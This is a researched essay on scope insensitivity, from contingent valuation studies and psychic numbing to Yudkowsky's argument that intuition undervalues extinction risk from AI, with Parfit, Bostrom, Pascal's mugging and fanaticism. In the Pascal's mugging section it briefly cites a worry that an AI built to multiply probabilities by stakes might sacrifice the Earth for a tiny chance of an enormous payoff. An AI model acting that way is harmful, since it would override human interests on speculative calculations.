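# Scope insensitivity and the argument that intuition undervalues extinction-scale risks from AI

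## What happens when people are asked to value larger and larger numbers?

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to value a good or a harm about the same regardless of its size or how many individuals it affects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, and others argue that because of this tendency, people cannot intuitively grasp how much would be lost in human extinction and so give too little weight to risks from advanced AI.

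Most of the evidence comes from environmental economics. Nobody sells the continued existence of a flock of geese, so it has no market price. Many economists instead estimate its value through contingent valuation, a survey method in which people read about a benefit and state the most they would give up to have it, called their willingness to pay. If the benefit grows a hundredfold and the answers hardly change, the respondents are insensitive to scope.

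The argument compares such answers with expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A plan with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 20,000 birds, and otherwise saving none, saves 2,000 birds in expectation, as many as a plan certain to save 2,000. Someone who values outcomes this way and counts every bird equally must value saving 20,000 birds ten times as much as saving 2,000. Whether value should add up this way across people is a separate, ethical question.

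### The bird study

The best-known experiment grew out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage using contingent valuation, a survey method. The damage would include lost non-use value, which is economists' term for the value of the coast to people who would never visit it. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a research organisation in North Carolina, to test whether surveys could measure this value. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the team's findings.

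In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia and gave each of them, at random, one of three versions of a questionnaire about ducks and geese. According to all three, waterfowl migrating through the central United States land on waste-oil ponds because they lack natural wetlands, and drown. Wire netting over the ponds would prevent this. Oil companies would pass on the cost, and shoppers were asked the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. The netting would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in the third.

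Of 1,205 completed questionnaires, the team kept 855. It excluded 206 that gave no number, 95 zeros that it read as protests (from people who thought, for instance, that households should not have to pay), 18 sums that were implausibly large for the respondent's income or in absolute terms, and 31 statistical outliers, nearly all of them $1,000 or more. Excluding 29 per cent of the sample is enough to make a reader suspicious, so it helps that the appendices give the results under other exclusion rules.

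| Mean yearly payment | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 855 usable answers | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Outliers put back | $162 | $127 | $134 |
| Top and bottom 10 per cent cut | $47 | $63 | $62 |

The median usable answer was $25 in every version. The amounts did not rise anywhere near a hundredfold however the outliers were treated, and when the outliers were included, the mean was highest for the smallest number of birds.

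The wording gave respondents some reason to answer alike. Each version also stated the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route ("much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%"), so anyone who went by the percentage saw a small fraction in every version. All three versions also proposed netting over the same kind of pond, so respondents who guessed at a fair share of the bill had no reason to guess higher when more birds were dying. The questionnaire's list of reasons for a positive answer included an estimate of what the covers would cost per household, a sum that seemed reasonable, and the amount the household usually gives to environmental causes. The team did not exclude people who chose these reasons. Some of those $25 answers may therefore have been contributions to the project rather than valuations of the birds.

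Exxon's funding raises a different worry, and the second edition of the book gives inconsistent accounts of the company's role. Kevin Boyle, a team member, writes in the foreword that Exxon neither pressed nor guided the choice of topics. In his preface, Desvousges recalls a request for proposals that listed the company's own research ideas, and he thanks its staff for "invaluable guidance". He also writes that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple scope test. An expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration took the finding seriously enough to recommend in 1993 that surveys of this kind be required to pass a scope test.

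### Two explanations from Kahneman

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman offered two accounts of why the number has little effect on people's valuations. The earlier one, in *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992), is that people who answer a valuation survey are buying moral satisfaction. A respondent imagines contributing to a good cause, enjoys the thought of having done so, and states a payment equal to what that feeling is worth to them. Supporting a large version of the cause feels much like supporting a small one, so the payment stays about the same.

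In their telephone survey, people who were asked only about better equipment and personnel for rescue work offered $123 on average. Another group offered $136 for environmental services as a whole, then divided up that sum and allotted $14 to the same rescue equipment and personnel. Paying for a small good can apparently give people nearly as much satisfaction as paying for a large one when they are asked about the small good on its own.

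In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) points out that motives don't matter to economists, who value a good at what people would actually pay for it, whatever pleasure paying gives them. He adds that theory predicts much of the drop from $123 to $14, since a person who has already bought a large bundle has less money and less need for any one item in it. He also doubts that the people who priced environmental services realised that these included disaster preparedness. These replies don't rule out moral satisfaction as a psychological explanation, but they show that the survey cannot establish it.

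Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, offer a later account that does not depend on the pleasure of giving. They propose that people value a group by its prototype, a typical member that stands in for the whole. A shopper who reads about the oil ponds pictures one exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, unable to get out. The shopper then chooses a sum of money that matches the strength of the feeling this picture produces. On this account, the number 200,000 does not affect the sum, because the shopper pictures the same single bird however many drown.

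Two kinds of evidence support this explanation beyond a single result. First, Kahneman and Ilana Ritov asked visitors to a San Francisco museum to judge 37 public issues. Some visitors said how much they would pay, while others rated importance, political support or expected satisfaction. The payments ranked the issues in much the same order as the ratings did (the rank correlations ran from 0.76 to 0.84), so the dollar amounts worked like another rating scale. Second, people also neglect size when no money is involved. When they look back on a painful medical procedure, they judge it largely by its typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted.

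Kahneman and colleagues find, however, that size affects people's valuations more when something draws attention to it and they have a standard for judging it large or small, as when one person sees several quantities in turn. Even then, people use size oddly. In unpublished work, Kahneman and Ritov told respondents that the population of some species in a coastal preserve had fallen by a given percentage, and varied both the appeal of the species and the size of the fall. Bigger falls drew bigger contributions, but the increase was about the same for every species, however appealing.

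An invented example shows why that is strange. Suppose a respondent would give $30 to undo a small loss of dolphins and $10 to undo the same loss of some drab fish. If the loss doubles, a respondent who multiplies the value of each animal by the number of animals would give $60 and $20, and the gap would grow from $20 to $40. Kahneman and Ritov found a pattern closer to $35 and $15. Respondents treated "a large decline" as one more bad feature of the situation and added a little for it. So people can notice scale without weighing it as expected value would require.

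### The dispute over the surveys

Carson's main complaint is that badly designed surveys had produced the effect. His sharpest example is the original study, from the 1980s, in which Kahneman reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to preserve the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson checked the published graph and found a difference of about 50 per cent. He also notes that no statistical test of the claim was ever published. A 50 per cent rise is still tiny compared with the difference in size between a district and a province, but it is much more than "slightly", the wording that textbooks went on repeating.

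Carson's argument about the birds is weaker. After cutting the top and bottom tenths of the data, he fits a line that rises by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the bird population saved, and the slope is statistically significant. But the underlying means are $47, $63 and $62, which do not rise steadily, and Carson concedes that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity if one accepts evidence from a quick mall survey. His argument about the companion experiment on oil spills is stronger. People offered less for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills, but they may have thought the wider programme less likely to work. They were told that both programmes would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from small spills, but that the wider one would prevent only 75 per cent of the damage from large spills.

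He also notes that stated payments vary enormously between goods, from 65 cents for a fish-management plan in Florida to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. This shows that people don't give the same answer to everything, but it is consistent with the prototype account, which predicts large differences between kinds of good and small ones between quantities of the same good.

In an external scope test, different people value different amounts, as in the bird study; in an internal test, each person values several amounts. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the published studies. According to Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, the review found that 27 of 59 studies of non-use values failed an external test. The review may have been strict in counting failures,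 since it appeared in a book that Whitehead, in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, describes as funded by BP, another oil company responsible for a large spill. Taken at face value, the count shows that failure is common, though more than half of the studies did not fail.

A failed test need not mean muddled thinking either. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collect thirteen explanations from the literature, several of them quite innocent:

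- Additional amounts of a good may really be worth less. In one survey about habitat for giant pandas, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200.
- Rent and other bills leave a household only a small sum to spare for causes of this sort, and a modest programme may already use it up.
- People may doubt that anyone will deliver the larger programme, and discount it accordingly.

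Lopes and Kipperberg asked separate groups of Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an Arctic oil spill of one of four sizes. At first, only the amounts for the smallest and largest spills differed reliably, at 1,086 and 1,869 kroner. The answers showed more sensitivity to size once the analysis accounted for how likely respondents thought the prevention programme was to work.

Kahneman and colleagues find the budget explanation implausible because the sums are so small. They remark that it would be wonderful news for polluters if a few clean lakes satisfied the public's whole demand for clean lakes. They seem to be right about the birds, at least, since saving the first 2,000 would have to be worth nearly as much as saving all 200,000, and it is hard to see why it would be. Doubts about whether the birds would actually be saved do not explain much either, since all three groups read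 about the same nets.

### How much does payment rise with size?

A pass or a fail is a crude result. With a large enough sample a trivial rise becomes significant, and with a small one a substantial rise can escape notice. Scope elasticity is more informative. It is the percentage rise in willingness to pay for a 1 per cent rise in the amount of the good, so that 1 means strict proportion and 0 means no response. With two amounts and two average payments the calculation is

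elasticity = ln(larger amount's payment ÷ smaller amount's payment) ÷ ln(larger amount ÷ smaller amount).

For the birds, the payment ratio is 88 ÷ 80, or 1.1, and the size ratio is 100. Dividing the logarithm of the first (0.095) by that of the second (4.605) gives 0.02. The other rows below apply the same formula to the published averages.

| Good | Rise in size | Rise in payment | Elasticity | Reported by |
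|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfowl | 100-fold | $80 to $88 | 0.02 | Desvousges and colleagues |
| Safer drinking water | about 600-fold | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 | Kahneman and colleagues |
| Fewer road injuries, UK | threefold | 29 per cent | 0.23 | Kahneman and colleagues |
| Wilderness, western US | about tenfold, by acreage | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 | Carson |
| Amazon rainforest, video | 2.5-fold | £6.27 to £10.49 | 0.56 | Chung |
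| Amazon rainforest, virtual reality | 2.5-fold | £7.20 to £12.76 | 0.62 | Chung |

An elasticity of 0.22 means that people pay about 1.7 times as much for a good ten times as large. At 0.02, they pay 5 per cent more. The elasticity also depends on how size is measured. The wilderness survey compared one area with all 57, and its elasticity falls from 0.44 to about 0.25 when size is counted in areas instead of acres.

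There is no agreed threshold for an adequate response to scope. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, Burrows and colleagues suggest 0.2 or 0.5, others accept anything reliably above zero, and one theoretical analysis holds that ordinary consumer preferences can yield any value between 0 and 1. The bird study falls below both numerical thresholds. The drinking-water study clears the lower one, although its respondents' valuations changed by a factor of four for a 600-fold difference in the risk of death.

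The Amazon figures are the most encouraging, but they come from the easiest test. Chung showed 246 people, most of them students, nine minutes of rainforest footage on a tablet or through a virtual-reality headset. Every participant then saw satellite images that zoomed to show the area each programme would cover, and said what they would pay to protect 20 per cent of the forest and what they would pay to protect 50 per cent. Chung's own elasticities, calculated with a midpoint formula, are 0.576 for video and 0.588 for virtual reality. Someone who has just named a price for 20 per cent can use it to judge 50 per cent, and may also feel that they should give a higher answer to be consistent. Kahneman and colleagues expect size to affect people's answers under these conditions. The shoppers in Georgia each saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with.

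Half of the participants in the Amazon study knew that the experimenter would pick one of their two answers at random and make them donate that amount. They offered roughly a fifth of what the others did, but even with real money at stake, they offered more for the larger programme. In the headset group, they offered £4.03 for the larger programme and £2.33 for the smaller one.

### When the numbers are people

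Willingness to pay to protect birds or forests is only indirect evidence of how people feel about human deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied those feelings directly. He uses the term "psychic numbing" for the weakening of feeling per victim, and sometimes of total feeling, as the number of victims grows. He compares it to how the senses work. A candle noticeably brightens a dark room but makes no visible difference in a bright one. Similarly, the first death in a disaster has great emotional force, while an increase from 87 deaths to 88 has almost none.

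In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked people to value sending clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp. People valued the aid more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. They were responding to the proportion saved, which was 41 per cent in the smaller camp and about 2 per cent in the larger one. In the bird study, people placed almost no extra value on saving more lives, whereas here they valued the same rescue less when more people were in danger. The refugee result may be more troubling for anyone worried about very large catastrophes, since it implies that the same amount of good can seem less worth doing when the disaster is larger.

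People may also feel most strongly for a single person. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

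The finding that people give more to help one identified child, such as Rokia, than to help victims described by statistics has not held up well. In a 2023 study in *Collabra: Psychology*, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no difference between the two. It was not an exact repeat, because their participants made hypothetical donations and the original participants gave real money. But they also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and pass over null ones. They interpret the evidence as showing less a preference for the single victim than a failure to respond to the number of victims. This undermines the popular story about Rokia but not the evidence for scope insensitivity.

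Psychologists call it the collapse of compassion when total feeling falls as the number of victims rises. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that people gave more towards treating one sick child, shown with a name and a photograph, than towards treating a group of eight. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne later found that people felt less for eight children than for one only if they expected to be asked for money. This suggests that some of the drop is self-protection, in which people suppress a feeling they suspect will cost them money.

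## Does the bias show that people undervalue human extinction?

None of these experiments asked anyone about human extinction. Yudkowsky gets from the experiments to extinction by an argument that he spreads over several essays. Written out as premises, it runs like this:

1. The strength of people's feelings about a harm does not rise in proportion to the number of individuals it affects.
2. Human extinction would be far larger than any disaster people have lived through.
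3. So people's feelings understate how bad extinction would be, and by more than they understate any familiar disaster.
4. So people deciding how much to do about the risk of extinction should calculate what is at stake instead of trusting their feelings.

Advanced AI comes in as one possible cause of extinction. Anyone who underrates extinction will also underrate whatever might bring it about.

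### From oil ponds to extinction

Yudkowsky's blog post *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) describes the bird study and similar studies but does not mention extinction. It concludes that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, should think with the part of the brain that handles "unexciting inky zeroes on paper", and not only with the part that pities the bird.

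Yudkowsky turned this into a slogan, "shut up and multiply", in a January 2008 post that he later revised as *Feeling Moral*. The post compares two ways of fighting a deadly disease. One saves 400 people for certain, and the other has a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain 400, although the gamble saves 450 in expectation. But most people choose the gamble when Yudkowsky describes the same options as 100 people dying for certain or a 10 per cent chance that all 500 die.

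People who switch like this are being inconsistent. The example is a good reason to distrust first reactions, but a weaker reason to replace them with multiplication. Someone who took the certain option under both descriptions would be cautious but consistent. Yudkowsky rules out this caution in a parenthetical remark that saving an extra life is worth no less when many others have already been saved.

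Yudkowsky explicitly moves from the experiments to distrusting intuition in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). He discusses the finding that people gave more towards treating one sick child than towards treating eight. He thinks it far more likely that the brain cannot multiply by eight than that people have discovered a moral truth, that each child's recovery matters less when others recover too. Having accepted that explanation for eight children, he sees no reason to treat people's indifference between 5,000 lives and 50,000 as wisdom either.

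He applies this to extinction in a book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). When a possible disaster grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, he writes, people do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. Separately, he suspects that catastrophes much larger than the worst in written history, which killed tens of millions of people, trigger a "different mode of thinking", and that extinction does so above all. He says that people who would never hurt a child hear about the end of the species and reply that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They treat extinction like the ending of a myth or film, where liking a sad ending is a matter of taste.

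Yudkowsky admits that this second claim is only an anecdotal observation, and that in 2008 there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The claim is also in tension with the first one. If people think about extinction differently from ordinary harms, then surveys about birds and drinking water, which are about ordinary harms, are poor evidence of how people think about extinction.

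### Where the size comes from

If we count only people alive today, extinction would kill about 8 billion, more than a hundred times as many as the Second World War did. That number is enough for the argument, but most of its defenders have a much larger one in mind, based on reasoning that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. If only deaths matter, they are right, since the first war kills 99 per cent of people and the second kills only 1 per cent more. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because survivors of the first could rebuild and carry on, while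 the second would end human history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, which would be less than a second if that whole possible history were a single day.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happy lives that could have followed. Others care little about such sums but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of future achievements, and so reach Parfit's conclusion without adding up lives.

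In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives (10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 100), over a million times the present population. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would therefore save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run as software. The claim that extinction would forfeit a future containing vastly more lives than exist today is known as astronomical stakes. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number can mislead, because anyone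 can invent a number large enough to outweigh the low probability, a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging.

Scope insensitivity explains indifference to the deaths of 8 billion living people better than it explains indifference to the 10^16 future people who would never be born. Someone who feels much the same about 8 million deaths and 8 billion is not responding to the difference in scale. But people who give no weight to those who will never be born may understand the scale and still exclude them, perhaps deliberately.

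### What a flat response can prove

Even if the shoppers in Georgia should have valued 200,000 birds a hundred times as highly as 2,000, that ratio doesn't determine which of their answers was right. Scaling up from $80 for 2,000 birds gives $8,000 for 200,000, while scaling down from $88 for 200,000 gives 88 cents for 2,000. Both corrections are strictly proportional, but the values they give differ by a factor of 91. People care far too little about large harms if the first correction is right, but far too much about small ones if the second is.

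The second correction looks more sensible for the birds, because the shoppers don't seem to have undervalued them. The United States had roughly 95 million households in 1991. If each had paid $80 a year, the country would have spent $7.6 billion to save 2,000 birds, or $3.8 million a bird. Even for the group that read about 200,000 birds, the national total would have come to about $42,000 a bird.

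So the argument needs an independent reason to trust how people value the small harm. There is a decent one for human lives, since hardly anyone, on reflection, thinks one child's death matters less than it feels like it does. Yudkowsky takes this for granted in *Feeling Moral*, where he treats a human life, with its decades of joys and pains, as worth far more than anyone's momentary comfort with a plan. If the value of one life is held fixed and people's feelings grow too little as the number of lives rises, then their feelings about millions of lives need correcting.

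Correcting these intuitions by multiplication requires a further premise, missing from the list above, that value adds up across lives. The experiments cannot support this premise, because they measure what people feel, not what they ought to feel. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that the worth of saving one life cannot depend on how many other people are alive on the far side of the planet, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. He also argues from repeated choices. Someone who spends $100 on five projects that each save 5,000 lives will save 25,000 people. If a single project could have saved 50,000 for the same $100, that person has done worse, assuming they prefer to save more people.

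Some philosophers reject adding lives up in this way, but their objection matters more for some findings than for others. Giving less to eight children than to one looks wrong to anyone who thinks it better to save more people. The respondents who offered four times as much to remove a risk of death 600 times as great did respond to the number. Their answers are mistaken only if value rises nearly in proportion to the number of lives at stake and a household's payment should rise with it.

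### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Eleven years later, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran the experiments that Yudkowsky wanted. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. People who chose the second, as Parfit did, counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

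Different participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In a fourth, humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

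| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. According to Schubert and colleagues, the figures in the plain version were low because people feel so strongly for the immediate victims that they concentrate on the deaths, and because they neglect what would have come afterwards.

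The best evidence of neglect is that the reminder more than doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit, which suggests that many had not thought about the future until they were reminded of it. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, because the instruction made it fairly obvious. Half of the British group and three-fifths of the American group still disagreed with Parfit after reading the reminder.

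The other versions are harder to read as corrections of a mistake. Many people value the zebra as a species more than they value individual zebras, and feel the reverse about humans, which is a difference in values. When the catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them, the harm to those alive is smaller, so it makes sense for the lost future to weigh more. In the American sample, this effect was too small to be statistically reliable. The utopian version changes the facts by making the future better than most people expect and guaranteeing that humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe. In the plain version, a participant might have cared a great deal about the future and still have thought the first 80 per cent of deaths the greater loss, because they doubted that civilisation could survive it.

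A separate survey in the same paper measured values directly. It asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Someone who answers 7 would give Bostrom's 10^16 lives far more weight than someone who answers 4. That is a disagreement about ethics, and thinking more carefully about large numbers won't settle it.

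Schubert and colleagues find it suggestive that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, though they say more research is needed. A high share of people devoted to reducing existential risk also found extinction uniquely bad. This shows that people's answers are related to what they do with their lives, but this group may well have met Parfit's argument before.

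None of the versions varied the number of future people, so the study does not test scope insensitivity about the future. Researchers could test it by telling one group that humanity could last another ten thousand years and a second group that it could last a billion, then comparing their answers.

In the survey of 183 Americans, 22 per cent said that human extinction would not be bad, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's anecdote about people who are unconcerned about it. But in the same chapter, Yudkowsky also warns against the kind of reasoning that would blame such answers on faulty psychology. He writes that people who know about biases can find one behind any uncomfortable argument, and that they should first show that the other side has its facts wrong.

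### A game that can end early

A second line of research studies people's choices instead of their opinions. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris, Kellen and colleagues (2024) designed a game of 100 rounds. In each round, players choose between a safe gamble and a risky one that pays more on average but carries a small chance of "extinction". Extinction stops players from earning anything more, and in one of the game's two versions it also wipes out everything they have won.

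To see how a good player would think in the first version, suppose the safe gamble pays £1 a round on average, and the risky one pays £1.50 but carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction. With 80 rounds to go, extinction would forfeit at least £80, so the risk costs £4 in expectation for an extra 50p. With five rounds to go, the risk costs about 25p, so the gamble is worth taking. The loss is the future that the player gives up, much as in Parfit's comparison.

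Players understood the difference between the two versions, and their choices broadly followed the pattern of the best strategy. *Decision making under extinction risk* (*Cognitive Psychology*, 2025) gives a fuller account, with three experiments that also covered near-extinction. Players again chose sensible kinds of strategy, but they chased losses, neglected opportunity costs and showed scope insensitivity. The neglect of opportunity costs may be the most telling, because the main opportunity cost of extinction in such a game is the money a player could have won in later rounds.

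The scope insensitivity in the game is less relevant to Yudkowsky's argument than the term implies. The game's quantities are payoffs, odds and rounds, and only the player's own bonus is at stake. The result suggests that people mishandle magnitudes even when they are playing for themselves and can learn from repetition, but it is not evidence of how they would weigh a billion deaths against a million.

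### Is concern low in the first place?

People say they care a lot about preventing human extinction, whereas we would expect them to say they care little if they had only weak feelings about it. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 183 Americans, who gave an average of 6 out of 7 when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent its own extinction. They also rated funding for this work as somewhat more important than funding for areas such as education and health care.

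Polling on AI points the same way. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 per cent agreed. Kestin and Soares (2026) report that figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, along with their own survey from a March 2026 Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the statement beforehand. That audience was not representative of the public, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found that only about 40 per cent agreed.

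People can endorse a priority without giving up anything for it, but these answers still make it doubtful that the main obstacle is a failure to see extinction as terrible. Many people may instead think it won't happen. According to 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, the researcher Spencer Greenberg found that over 30 per cent of the Americans he surveyed put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 10 million, the expected toll among people alive today is 800 deaths over those 50 years, fewer than road crashes cause worldwide in a day. Someone who believed that figure and cared only about people alive today could ignore extinction risk without undervaluing extinction.

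Such confidence may be a mistake, and Yudkowsky cites better evidence for this than the bird study. He describes a 1977 experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. He also notes that people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and nobody remembers an extinction. These are errors about probability, though, and correcting them requires evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is rather than larger numbers of potential victims.

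Governments may neglect extinction risks even if citizens judge them correctly. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, accepts that people find it hard to think about small probabilities and unprecedented events, but he attributes much of the neglect to incentives. A politician who spends money on a disaster that will probably not occur during their term can point to few results. A country that pays to deflect an asteroid protects every other country for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Future generations, who have the most to lose, cannot vote. Low spending on extinction risks is therefore weak evidence that people undervalue extinction.

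The legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified a bias that works in the other direction. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 and $10. Sunstein worried that vivid worst cases push governments into costly overreactions to remote dangers.

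Vividness can reverse the effect of scope. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, business students about to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance that covered the entire trip.

Scope insensitivity, then, leads people to worry too little about a vast but unlikely harm, while probability neglect leads them to worry too much. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how vivid the danger is. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. A reader who pictures those films might well worry more about a small risk from AI than a calculation limited to people now alive would justify.

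## Can enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities and shaky estimates?

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), published three months before he told readers to "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky described a case in which he refused to follow the multiplication himself. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows (^) are a notation for very large numbers. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The mugger's number has four arrows and is far larger.

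Doubting the story does little to offset a number that large. One formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability of the story shrinks. Multiplying the number of victims by that probability therefore favors handing over the money.

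Yudkowsky would sooner question his "grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI built to multiply probabilities by stakes would have no instinct to hold it back, and might give up the Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people. The case is awkward for his argument about extinction, because he refuses on the ground that so many lives don't feel as if they are really at stake, and the bird study gives us reason to distrust such feelings about very large numbers.

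One reply is that the mugger might be just as likely to kill the people if he is paid. This works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, since even a small difference in their probabilities, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would decide whether to pay. A better reply, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, is that if 3^^^^3 people exist, hardly any of them can decide the fate of all the rest, so the chance of being someone who can should shrink as the number grows.

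In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger makes Pascal a promise instead of a threat. Pascal values every happy day equally, so 2,000 are twice as good as 1,000, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the odds that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands it over.

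### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any rule Pascal could use to refuse such bets has a drawback. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower chance, and so on for 50,000 swaps.

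If each swap cuts the probability by 1 per cent of its current level, the chance left after 1,000 swaps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Someone who started with one guaranteed year of life now has that chance of living 10^1000 years, and will almost certainly get nothing. Making all 1,000 swaps seems mad, even though each one looked well worth making.

Accepting the last ticket means accepting fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worth giving up for some tiny chance of a large enough good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends this view even when $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate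 of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is Yudkowsky's argument about scope applied to probability, and it has a similar weakness. Treating 1 in 100 like 1 in a million is a mistake, but that doesn't show that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^100 is a mistake.

Wilkinson has a stronger argument from consistency. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two odd results. Either multiplying every payoff by the same amount can change which gamble is better, or an imperceptible difference in probability can matter more than an astronomical difference in value.

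But fanaticism breaks rules that look just as secure. Consider a gamble that pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can pay. Someone who has played once should therefore want to trade their winnings, whatever they are, for another go. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite good.

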